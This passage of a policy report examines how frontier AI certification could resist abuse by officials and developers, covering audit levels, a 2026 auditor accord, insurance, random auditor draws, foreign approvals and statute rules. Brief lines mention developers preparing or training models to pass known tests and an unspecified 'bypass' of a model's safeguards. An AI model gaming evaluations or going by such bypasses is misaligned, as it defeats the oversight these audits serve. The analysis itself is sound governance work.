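| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and broader checks of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough checking to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A determined developer could therefore still deceive an honest auditor at the two audit levels available soon. A certifier friendly to the developer could accept such an audit and later say truthfully that it had followed the accepted standard. A law should at least require each certificate to show its audit level, so that buyers and judges do not mistake a basic audit for a thorough one.

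Outside testers normally send their prompts through the developer's own service, where the developer can read them and could prepare its model for the next round. Technical work is reducing this risk. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini with the prompts hidden from Google and the model hidden from AVERI. To do this, the pilot used hardware attestation, in which a computer proves what software it is running. According to the report on the pilot, outsiders still had to trust Google for some steps.

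Secret prompts also create a risk for the developer. If the auditor is hostile, or answers to a hostile official, the developer cannot inspect the prompts to show that the test was unfair. A second auditor with access to the same prompts could rerun the test, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

### The December deadline and the Connecticut pilot

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a two-page accord that adopted outside auditing without a law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: the companies would run their own safety controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and report to an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding.

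On December 3 the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, met the companies to set dates. Stan reported that the White House published the commitments that evening on its Rapid Response 47 account on X. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the statement, in which the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31. They will also aim to have a board committee review compliance by January 31, 2027. The commitments don't set a deadline for the auditors to finish or require anyone to publish the findings.

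The accord also does not define who may be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO*. A company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls, or limit the audit to a few easy questions. Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap is real. The gap also lets officials decide afterwards that a critic's auditor was not independent enough.

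Emil Michael, a vice chair of the SI Force, wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, one of the six signatories. The accord gives him no power to reject an auditor. But a company that wants to avoid another dispute might ask informally whether its choice of auditor is acceptable, and that would leave nothing to challenge in court.

Connecticut has gone further by writing auditors into law. Governor Ned Lamont signed the state's AI law on May 27, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). The consumer protection department will run a pilot and may approve up to five verifiers, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's bill analysis (2026). They will check compliance with the state's AI and data privacy laws, a much narrower job than judging whether a frontier model could help cause a catastrophe. A certificate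 will help a company in court but won't make it immune. A failed California bill, SB 813, would have given certified developers stronger legal protection.

The pilot, which an outside policy institute will evaluate, could produce the first useful evidence on whether paid AI verifiers ever fail a client. However, the department could easily use the cap of five as an excuse to turn an auditor away. The department is also part of the state government, so the pilot will not test what happens when a licensor is hostile unless Connecticut's politics change in an unusual way.

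### Insurers in place of auditors

The Institute for Law and AI thinks letting developers pick and pay their certifiers is a basic flaw in the IVO model. The institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer would assess the developer, set a price and perhaps demand better safeguards before offering cover. It would risk its own money by being lenient, whereas a lenient IVO gains a client and risks its reputation.

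Relying on insurers works best for harms that are common enough to price and small enough to pay for. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, but the insurer's expected payout is only $1 million. The insurer has one five-hundredth of the incentive society would want it to have to prevent the damage. Raising the limit would help until no insurer could afford to offer the policy.

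Insurers may not want to cover AI risks at all. Brundage and colleagues note that some have asked regulators for permission to exclude these risks from their policies, and urge governments to answer quickly. If cover were compulsory and no insurer sold it, the requirement would effectively be a ban.

Insurance spreads political control more widely, because each US state regulates its own insurance market and many large insurers are foreign. But an official who wanted to hurt an AI developer could still pressure its insurers, as New York's financial regulator allegedly pressured the NRA's, and an insurer with many other customers would have little reason to resist. Insurance therefore seems more useful alongside audits, as a second opinion from a company with money at stake, than as a replacement for them.

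### Picking auditors by lot

Suppose that of five licensed auditors, three are honest, one approves anyone who hires it, and one does whatever the administration wants. Leaving aside honest mistakes, how often a bad auditor can do harm depends on how auditors are picked.

| Who picks the auditor | A critic's safe model fails | A friend's dangerous model passes |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 0% | 100% |
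| An official acting in bad faith | 100% | 100% |
| A random draw from all five | 20% | 40% |
| A random draw after the official delicenses the three honest auditors | 50% | 100% |

Letting developers choose their auditor protects critics best but does not protect the public at all. Drawing the auditor at random protects critics slightly less and the public much more, and drawing several auditors for each case would improve protection for both. Paying auditors centrally should also help with the auditor that approves anyone, since leniency would no longer bring it work.

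As the last row shows, random assignment has a limit: an official who controls the list of auditors can influence the choice without rigging the draw. An honest draw would also be hard to verify unless the law required officials to publish the list and the method beforehand, since an official could otherwise repeat the draw until the preferred auditor came up.

Industry is likely to resist having its auditors assigned. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign the agencies instead. The final law only required a study and let regulators decide whether to adopt the system, which they never did.

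### Pooled fees and several licensors

Under a pooled system, developers would pay into a fund, which would pay whichever auditor the draw selected. No developer could then punish a strict auditor by taking its business away. But a hostile official running the fund could put financial pressure on a particular auditor by paying it late or questioning its bills. A legislature could reduce this risk by fixing the fees in advance, making payment automatic when the auditor delivers its report, and keeping the fund out of the annual budget.

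If an auditor could work with a license from any one of several licensors, such as a federal agency and several state attorneys general, no single official could remove it from the list. But a weak auditor would need only one careless licensor. Europe's notified bodies have this weakness, because each national government designates its own and manufacturers may use any of them. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as makers of a hip implant with a dangerous design and found a certifier in Slovakia willing to approve it.

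A system with several licensors therefore needs a common minimum standard and repeat tests by auditors from outside each licensor's own list. Assigning auditors at random also helps, because a developer that cannot choose its auditor gains little from the existence of a weak one.

### Protecting an auditor's licence

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the firms that audit American companies. The proposed body would be a nonprofit, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

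The PCAOB's history suggests that nonprofit status provides little independence. Congress originally allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to dismiss board members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010. The SEC removed the board's chair in 2021, a few months after a new president took office. Another chair resigned in 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman. Neither chair is known to have been forced out over a particular audit, but an official who wanted to do that would have the power.

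The Administrative Procedure Act already requires a federal agency, in most cases, to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before withdrawing a licence. The exceptions are wilful misconduct and cases where "public health, interest, or safety" requires faster action. A bad-faith official would claim the safety exception, which fits almost anything to do with frontier AI. A certification law could require a judge to approve any emergency withdrawal within a few days.

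The law should also say what happens to an auditor's existing certificates when it loses its licence. If they lapsed immediately, one order could take several developers' products off the market. If they stayed valid permanently, a corrupt auditor's clients would keep the certificates they had bought. A reasonable compromise is to keep existing certificates in force for perhaps sixty days while a randomly drawn replacement repeats the audits. The government could still use its emergency powers against a model that posed an immediate danger.

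Refusing an auditor a licence is harder to police than revoking one, because a new applicant has no licence to defend and may not have the money to sue. The law could help by giving the licensor a deadline and a list of permitted reasons for refusal. It could also suspend the certificate requirement whenever the number of licensed auditors fell below a set minimum. That would stop an official from blocking every developer by refusing to license any auditors, but it would also exempt developers when competent auditors were simply scarce.

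Competent private auditors may well be scarce for some time. Ball lists only a handful of existing organisations that could grow into the role, and several specialise in research or testing instead of full audits. Many of the people with the right skills have worked for the developers they would be judging. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for staff who move between the two, which would improve independence but shrink the supply further. With only two or three competent auditors, officials could not assign them at random, rotate them and remove the bad ones without leaving some developers without an auditor.

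## Can approval from another country or state replace a certifier that has failed?

A government that licenses private auditors can run short of them or deliberately create a shortage. Other jurisdictions have their own testers and regulators, whom the American president does not appoint. Mirroring means accepting another jurisdiction's approval, or keeping one ready, as a check on the domestic certifier or a substitute for it.

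Approval from another country or state takes three forms. Under reliance, a regulator approves a product largely because a trusted foreign regulator already has. In parallel review, two authorities examine the same product and each decides for its own territory. A company can also obtain a standby licence abroad in case its own government lets the domestic one lapse. All three can provide evidence, customers and time, but none can make a banned product legal at home.

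### Reliance: Britain's sixty-day route for medicines

Since January 2024, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has run a fast route for drugs that certain foreign regulators have already approved. The *International Recognition Procedure* accepts approvals from Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, the United States, and the European Union with its close neighbours. The MHRA kept the same list when it revised its guidance in July 2026.

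The company must submit the foreign regulator's complete assessment reports, with only personal information redacted, according to the MHRA. If the foreign approval is less than two years old and the case is simple, the MHRA aims to decide within 60 days. For harder cases, such as a drug with a new kind of active ingredient, the target is 110 days, and the clock can stop once, for up to 60 days, while the company answers questions. *UK's MHRA approves first drug under international recognition procedure* (Eglovitch, 2024) reported that the first approval, for an Amgen bone cancer drug, came about two months after the route opened.

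The route saves an honest regulator time, but it would do little to restrain one acting in bad faith. The MHRA can still reject any application whose evidence it considers too weak. If major objections remain at day 110, the application moves to the ordinary 210-day timetable, so a hostile official could delay it just by raising a major objection and keeping it open. To restrain that official, the law would have to let the foreign approval take effect automatically unless the regulator published specific reasons for refusing it by the deadline.

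The rules guard better against a careless approval. The foreign regulator must have done its own full review, not relied on another regulator's approval. Otherwise several countries could approve a drug on the basis of one poor review, and their approvals would look like independent agreement. Applicants must also disclose whether another regulator on the list has refused or withdrawn the same drug, and explain why.

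The foreign reports could help a developer even if the certifier ignored them. Because the developer has to collect the reports to apply, it holds a full technical assessment that its own government did not write and can't suppress. It could show that assessment to a judge or a congressional committee.

Relying on another regulator's approval works best when the two regulators' rules already match. Citeline's *UK's International Recognition Procedure* reported that drug companies with an EU approval could expect a British one within 60 days, while those using another regulator's approval might wait longer. EU drug requirements resemble Britain's, but AI regulators have no similar set of shared rules.

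The product also has to be the same as the one approved elsewhere. For a drug, this means the same ingredients in the same amounts. A developer could prove that two copies of a model's weights are identical by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. But the classifiers that screen users' requests run separately from the model, and Anthropic changed Fable's safety by adding a classifier, without replacing the model. A foreign approval would have to specify those safeguards too, and it would go out of date whenever the developer adjusted them.

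A second review of even 60 days would use up a third of a model's six-month lead, on top of the time the first regulator took. For frontier AI, the two reviews would therefore have to run at the same time.

### Parallel review: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system had pushed the aircraft's nose down on its own. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the 737 MAX. The Democratic majority of a House committee later concluded that the FAA had failed in both its oversight of Boeing and its certification, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*. Because regulators elsewhere had largely accepted the FAA's work, its mistake spread to other countries.

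After the second MAX crash, other regulators grounded the aircraft without waiting for the FAA. China did so on March 11, the EU on March 12 and Canada on March 13. Canada cited satellite data that suggested the two flights had behaved alike, and the FAA pointed to similar evidence when it grounded the MAX later that day. The House Transportation Committee (2020) noted that the FAA acted only after these three, and NBC San Diego reported an official finding that it was the last major aviation regulator to ground the aircraft.

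That finding came from the Transportation Department's inspector general, who also learned that FAA engineers had recommended a grounding but senior officials had decided to wait for more data. Wallace's CNN report on the findings noted that the FAA also had data suggesting the crashes were unrelated. The inspector general thought the delay fitted the agency's habit of waiting for detailed data. That looks like caution, but an official protecting Boeing could also have claimed to be waiting for more data.

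Foreign regulators could act quickly because each controlled its own airspace. They could not ground planes inside the United States, but they could leave the FAA as the only major regulator still letting the MAX fly, and produce evidence that it would have had to explain away. A dishonest agency might have held out longer while American passengers kept flying on the plane.

Canadian and European regulators did their own checks on the 737 MAX rather than immediately trusting the FAA again. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reported that the American, Canadian and European authorities had each run test flights and listed their own required design changes. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, and Canada and the EU followed two months later.

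Parallel review mainly protects against wrongful approval. It can also expose a wrongful refusal if one authority blocks a product that several others have tested and passed, but the company still cannot sell the product where the refusal applies.

### Standby: TVN24's Dutch licence

In 2021, the American company Discovery owned TVN24, Poland's most popular news channel. The channel's Polish licence was due to expire on September 26, and its owners complained that the regulator had stalled the renewal for a year and a half (CEETV, *TVN24 secures broadcasting license in the Netherlands*, 2021). On August 16 the channel announced that it had obtained a Dutch licence. EU law lets a channel licensed in one member state broadcast into the others, so TVN24 could have stayed on air in Poland without a Polish licence (Reuters, *Discovery's Polish news channel TVN24 obtains Dutch licence*, 2021).

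Poland's regulator renewed the licence four days before it ran out. The Dutch licence may have helped, since the channel could now stay on air even if Poland refused. But the US Secretary of State had also publicly objected to Poland's treatment of the company, and Discovery had threatened to use an investment treaty against the Polish government. Nobody can separate the effects of these pressures.

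The standby licence also protected against only one threat. That August, the lower house of Poland's parliament had passed a bill to tighten limits on foreign ownership of broadcasters. A Discovery executive told Reuters that the Dutch licence "does not in any way solve the situation" the bill created. Poland's president vetoed the bill in December. If he had signed it, the government could have forced a sale without acting against the licence.

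A standby licence also lasts only as long as the agreement between the two countries. Before Brexit, more than half of Europe's roughly 2,200 television channels used British licences, according to Bird & Bird's *Media regulatory Brexit from a Dutch perspective*. From January 1, 2021, those licences no longer automatically covered the EU. An older treaty still protects British channels in some EU countries, but not in the Netherlands.

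### States and doctors against the federal vaccine panel

In 2025, many American states began replacing a federal committee's vaccine advice with advice from other sources. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and states had usually followed its advice. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, removed all 17 members and chose new ones. By January 2026, the CDC had cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 13 to 7.

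Kates and Bell (2026), in *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines*, counted 28 states, including the District of Columbia, that had departed from federal advice on at least some childhood vaccines by January 20. Most followed the American Academy of Pediatrics, whose schedule covers eighteen diseases (Becker's Hospital Review, *Pediatric group breaks with CDC’s revised vaccine schedule*, 2026). Two alliances of states, one on the West Coast and one in the Northeast, coordinated their advice. The main association of health insurers said its members would keep covering the vaccines free of charge at least through 2026 (KFF, *Tracking State Actions on Vaccine Policy and Access*).

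The states could act quickly because federal vaccine advice is mostly non-binding, so they didn't need permission to ignore it. They could also use the pediatricians' schedule, which largely matched what the federal government had recommended for years, instead of writing a new standard, whereas AI has no old standard to return to.

States' decisions to replace federal vaccine advice also largely followed party lines. By March 10, 29 states and the District of Columbia had broken with that advice, including every state with a Democratic governor, according to Healthcare Journal of Baton Rouge's *29 States and D.C. Now Reject Federal Vaccine Guidance*. Virginia joined them in February, shortly after a Democrat succeeded a Republican as governor, though the evidence on vaccines had not changed in those weeks. Four states with Republican governors had also departed from some of the federal advice,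 so party was not the whole explanation, but the official advice a family received came to depend heavily on who governed its state.

The states could not replace everything ACIP does, because it also decides which vaccines a federal programme, Vaccines for Children, buys for children whose families might not be able to afford them. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) quotes Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, calling the medical societies' advice "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one". He said they lacked the resources to replace a working committee.

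The pediatricians and other medical groups also sued. On March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy blocked the reduced schedule, set aside votes the new committee had taken, and barred 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. He found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring advisory committees to be balanced and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy ruled on how Kennedy had chosen the members and did not have to decide whether Kennedy was sincere. Kennedy may well believe what he says about vaccines, in which case he did not act in bad faith and a rule on motives would not catch what he did.

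The ruling left the federal government with no functioning panel. Stobbe (2026), in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*, reported in September that decisions had stopped. The government appealed only the ban on the 13 appointees. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reported that the government's lawyer argued at an October 6 hearing in Boston that the ban kept the panel from meeting, and that the chief judge said the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was justified. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled since, and the health department is taking nominations for new members until December 31.

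Meanwhile, President Trump bypassed the committee. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reported that in August he signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children. A court that stops an improperly chosen body from acting can't do that body's work itself. An AI law that required a certificate would therefore need to name a fallback certifier in advance. Otherwise, a successful lawsuit against the certifier could leave every developer unable to release anything.

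### Who could check AI models from abroad

The EU has the clearest legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, get access to the models for testing, and require developers to reduce risks. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with an annual turnover of $60 billion, the maximum fine is $1.8 billion.

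A law amending the AI Act took effect on July 27 (CADE Project, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026). It makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI systems built into the largest online platforms (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). It also delayed the separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as some uses in hiring, until December 2027 at the earliest (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

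These powers amount to parallel review. If an American certifier approved a dangerous model made by a friend, the AI Office could still test the model and act against it in Europe, as regulators did with the 737 MAX. The office may struggle to do this often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

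The AI Act is much less useful for reliance. Developers do not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, so they receive no European certificate that an American judge, insurer or certifier could accept. A developer wrongly refused at home could show that it had met its European duties and that the AI Office had not intervened, but an understaffed regulator may not have examined the model.

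Britain's AI Security Institute is closer to a testing laboratory. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, a research body with no power to approve or block models. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A British test report could show whether an American certifier's stated concern was real. But the institute gets access to models only by agreement, so a developer with something to hide could refuse.

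In November 2024 the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Canada and five other countries launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but it does not issue certificates. In December 2025 it dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a wider trend of governments renaming their institutes and summits and talking less about safety.

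Common testing methods would make foreign findings easier to compare with American ones, but would also make it more likely that all the institutes miss the same danger.

CSIS found a good deal of agreement about what developers should do, such as publishing a safety framework and assessing risks, but less about which models and harms to cover. The EU uses lower size thresholds than American states do, and counts large-scale manipulation and violations of rights among the risks it covers. An EU objection on those grounds would give an American court little evidence about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

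Foreign governments might accept a private auditor's report more readily than another government's certificate. Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, hopes this would spare developers from answering to each government separately. No government has yet agreed to accept such audits.

### What a foreign approval cannot undo

Even if the AI Office and Britain's institute had both tested Fable 5 in June 2026 and found its safeguards adequate, Commerce Secretary Lutnick's order would still have been in force, because export controls apply to a technology wherever it goes and a foreign certificate has no effect on them.

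The order covered every foreign national, so as written it would also have stopped British government scientists from testing the models. A certifier that controls exports can shut out the people best placed to contradict it. Congress could exempt named testing bodies in allied countries, but an official could claim that the danger was too great to let even those bodies test the models.

The EU's AI Office can now demand access to a model, and a US export order could make granting that access a crime. The developer would then have to choose between a European fine and American prosecution. Most would presumably obey the US government, because it could arrest their executives.

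Leaving the country would not help a frontier developer much. TVN24 could use a Dutch licence because its signal could legally enter Poland from abroad while its journalists stayed in Warsaw. A frontier developer would need data centres, engineers and the model's weights abroad, and sending the weights there is an export. An official who objected to the model could refuse the export licence as well.

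A foreign approval helps a refused developer far more if the domestic certificate is voluntary, because a British or Japanese test report could restore some of the developer's credibility with courts, customers and insurers. Congress could go further and let developers claim the legal protection based on an approval from a listed foreign authority. State certificates could help in the same way if federal law did not override them. Under a mandatory licence, a foreign approval would count only if American law changed.

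### Shopping for the easiest approver

If a foreign approval can replace a domestic one, developers will look for the most lenient authority, as medical device manufacturers could in Europe. The invented figures from the earlier worked example show how quickly the risk grows. Suppose the home certifier and two foreign authorities each go wrong 24 percent of the time, independently of one another.

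| What a developer needs | Wrongful refusal | Wrongful approval |
|---|---|---|
| Home approval only | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Approval from any one of the three | 1.4% | 56.1% |
| Home approval, or approval from both foreign authorities | 10.1% | 28.4% |
| Approval from any two of the three | 14.5% | 14.5% |

If any one of three authorities (the home certifier and two foreign ones) can approve a model, wrongful refusals almost disappear, but more than half of dangerous models get through. Letting the foreign authorities override a refusal only when both agree cuts wrongful refusals by more than half and raises wrongful approvals only slightly, but the home certifier can still approve a friend's model alone. Requiring approval from any two of the three guards against both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, but it would let foreign authorities block an American product in America, which Congress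 would be very unlikely to accept.

A milder rule would let foreign approvals shift the burden of proof. If two listed authorities had tested a model and passed it, the home certifier would have to justify its refusal to a judge within days, with evidence. If a foreign authority found a model dangerous, the home certifier would have to re-examine its own approval and publish the result. Neither rule would give a foreign government the final decision, so developers would gain less by shopping for a lenient certifier. Requiring them to disclose refusals elsewhere, as the MHRA requires of applicants, would reduce that gain further.

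### Other governments have politics too

In September 2026 the media minister of the Netherlands, which had offered TVN24 a refuge, obtained the legal authority to strip the far-right broadcaster Ongehoord Nederland of its licence, according to DutchNews' *Minister given permission to axe far-right TV broadcaster* (2026). The case has a documented basis. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the public broadcasting organisation fined Ongehoord Nederland three times in 2022 and 2023, twice for systematic breaches of its journalism code and once for failing to cooperate. Even so, a broadcaster that supports the far right might not choose the Netherlands for its standby licence.

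China was the first major regulator to ground the 737 MAX, and that decision was right. Chinese airlines did not fly the plane again until January 2023, more than two years after American ones. The delay may have reflected safety concerns, but it also suited a government that was in a trade dispute with Washington and developing a rival aircraft.

The EU also has commercial interests in AI, since most of the developers its rules affect are American and it would like European ones to grow. If the AI Office found a fault in an American model during a trade dispute, the US government would probably dismiss the finding as protectionism, whether or not it was right. A friendly government that wanted a trade deal or American weapons might instead avoid contradicting an American certifier by not testing the model.

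These pressures rarely push every country in the same direction at once, so it is safer to list several foreign authorities than to depend on one. If Congress wrote the list into a statute, it would also be harder for an official to change after an unwelcome finding. But Congress would have to choose the list years in advance, without knowing which governments would still deserve trust.

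## Which rules in the certifier's own statute make abuse harder?

Foreign approvals and court rulings come after a certifier has acted. Congress can also write the certifier's statute to give a dishonest official fewer ways to abuse it. The easiest abuse is to leave an application unanswered, so the statute has to specify what happens when the certifier doesn't respond.

### When the certifier misses its deadline

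The law can let the model go ahead, make it wait, or pass the decision to someone else.

| Default rule | Hostile certifier | Friendly certifier | Honest but overworked certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model may go ahead | Must refuse openly or find a way to stop the clock | Can let a dangerous model through unsigned | Lets through models nobody has checked |
| The model must wait | Can block a safe model without giving a reason | Must sign an approval | Holds up safe models |
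| Another body decides | Loses control of the case | Loses control of the case | Passes on its backlog |

The United States has tried the first two rules in its drug law. Under the 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already widely used abroad. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts that supervisors gave the file to their newest reviewer, the pharmacologist Frances Kelsey, as her second application because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

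Kelsey had no data showing that thalidomide was dangerous, but Merrell's evidence of safety relied on testimonials and on the drug's use in other countries, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). The FDA could restart the 60 days whenever it needed more information, and Kelsey did this several times. In May 1961 she wrote to Merrell that it had apparently known of evidence of nerve damage and had not disclosed it openly. She also had help from someone who knew the approval process from the inside, the FDA whistleblower Barbara Moulton, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*

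That November, doctors in Germany linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but few in the United States. The American cases occurred partly because the law controlled sales but not trials, so Merrell could give samples to more than a thousand American doctors. An AI statute that covered only public release would leave a similar gap for models given early to "trusted partners".

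Until 1962, a new drug application took effect automatically. Congress then required the FDA's affirmative approval (U.S. Supreme Court, 1973). The law gave the FDA 180 days to decide, but a drug stays off the market if the agency takes longer, as Plan B's manufacturer found.

Kelsey's questions were good, but the rule did not require them to be, so an official with a grudge could have used the same method. The limits on stopping the clock therefore matter about as much as the default.

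Officials can stretch even a strict deadline. Under the Clean Water Act, a state has at most a year to certify that a project meets its water standards, or it loses the power to object. For more than a decade, California and Oregon had an agreement with the owner of several dams on the Klamath River to withdraw and resubmit the same request every year. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the states had given up that power. An AI statute could allow only one pause of fixed length per application, and only for a written question whose answer could change the decision.

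### Approvals just before a deadline

A deadline can affect decisions even if missing it has no automatic consequence. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency committed to deciding most applications by set dates. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals clustered in the weeks before those dates. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

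Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of other drugs of later being withdrawn by their maker for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The estimates are rough because few drugs were withdrawn, and the plausible range for the first figure runs from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2 percent of other drugs were withdrawn, the central estimate would imply about 10 percent for the last-minute approvals, but the range would allow anything from 2.6 to 36 percent.

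FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's records showed no significant difference. The authors corrected their data and stood by their conclusion. Carpenter and three other co-authors reported a similar pattern in 2012. Hurried work could explain it, but reviewers may also spend the most time on the drugs they doubt most, and those drugs would cause more trouble whatever the deadline.

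Either explanation is a reason for caution about deadlines in AI certification. A rule that approves a model automatically on day 60 would put more pressure on a doubtful reviewer than the FDA's deadlines do. It would also help a certifier who wanted to favour a friend, since one more approval on day 59 would look like all the others.

### Passing the decision to someone else

American law already has a rule that lets a case move from an agency to a court when the agency doesn't decide in time. Someone injured by a federal employee's negligence must first claim compensation from the agency. If the agency has not decided within six months, the claimant may treat the silence as a refusal and go to court.

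An AI statute could similarly let a developer take its file to a backup certifier on day 31. The model would stay unreleased in the meantime, so a friendly certifier could not approve it by doing nothing. If the backup had 15 days, the two reviews would take up at most a quarter of a model's six-month lead.

The backup could be a panel of randomly chosen auditors, or a judge with technical advisers. It must not answer to the same person as the certifier. Export licensing does not meet this requirement, because disputes between departments move up towards the president.

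A hostile certifier would probably respond by refusing on day 30 with a paragraph of boilerplate, so the statute would have to treat a refusal without specific findings as silence. An honest but understaffed certifier could send so many cases to the backup that the backup became the main certifier, despite having less money and experience. Congress would therefore have to fund both the certifier and the backup.

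### Fixed criteria and secret tests

If a certifier must publish its criteria before a developer applies, it can't tighten them midway for a critic or loosen them for a friend. In June 2026 there were no such criteria. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to make officials comfortable with a broad release, so they would refuse every request.

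Published criteria also help a developer in court if the statute says the certifier "shall" approve a model that meets them. Constitutional due process generally protects a benefit that the law entitles someone to, but not one that an official may grant or withhold at will. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) recommend that regulators define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins.

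Officials can still write criteria that only one company will fail. Criteria also go out of date quickly. Ball thought a safety standard published in June might be irrelevant by September, and Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. A certifier bound to an old list of criteria would have to approve a model with a dangerous new ability the list did not mention.

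Secrecy makes abuse harder to prevent, but some secrecy may be necessary. A published test for cyberattack skills could show attackers what to try, and developers could train their models to pass it. Sexton wants reviewers to consult intelligence agencies, and the evidence that a model is dangerous may come from them.

The statute could make the certifier publish the result a model must achieve, such as giving a novice no significant help with a nerve agent, while keeping the test itself secret. Before anyone applied, the certifier would also publish a cryptographic hash of the test and its pass mark. A judge or cleared auditor could later check both against the hash to confirm that nobody had changed them after seeing whose model it was, though this would not show whether the test was any good.

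New criteria would apply only to later applications. To act on a new danger in a model already under review, the certifier would need an emergency order, subject to the limits described below.

### Written reasons and published results

Requiring reasons before a decision takes effect stops officials from finding a justification afterwards, as the Pentagon did in its memo on Anthropic. Officials can still write a plausible false reason, but a court or a journalist then has something to check.

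The certifier should have to justify approvals as well as denials. Export licensing requires departments to justify only denials, and under such a rule a certifier could favor its friends without explaining why. The certifier should also have to justify lifting a restriction. Sexton notes that the administration never explained what had changed to make Anthropic's model safe.

Officials who control test results can hide a friend's failure or misdescribe a critic's. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on AI models, and in August Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) attributes the halt to administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. That article is unsigned, and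 the Associated Press confirms only that publication stopped. Whether or not those officials ordered the halt, CAISI could stop publishing because no statute required it to publish.

Secrecy can also let a developer misrepresent an honest refusal. For decades the FDA kept its refusal letters confidential. In 2015 FDA staff compared 61 of them with the companies' press releases. Seven letters noted a higher death rate among patients taking the drug, but only one of those companies mentioned it. The FDA began releasing such letters in 2025.

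Some AI test results would have to stay secret. The certifier could publish the score and the pass mark, and send the full report to the developer, the congressional committees and an inspector general. But an official could still exaggerate the danger to withhold more, so someone outside the agency should review what the agency withholds.

### Treating similar models alike

An equal-treatment rule would require the certifier to test comparable models for the same flaw before restricting one of them, or within a few days of an emergency order. In June, officials would have had to try Amazon's bypass on GPT-5.5 as well as Fable. If both models gave the same answers, the certifier would have to restrict both, restrict neither, or explain why it was treating them differently.

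Requiring the certifier to test comparable rival models is probably the best rule against singling out a critic, because it produces evidence of bias that a developer could not easily get on its own. How well the rule works depends on who decides which models are comparable. Officials said that no rival had reached Mythos's level, and under a vague rule that claim would have excused them from testing any rival. The statute could define comparable models by benchmark scores, or let the restricted developer name two rivals for comparison.

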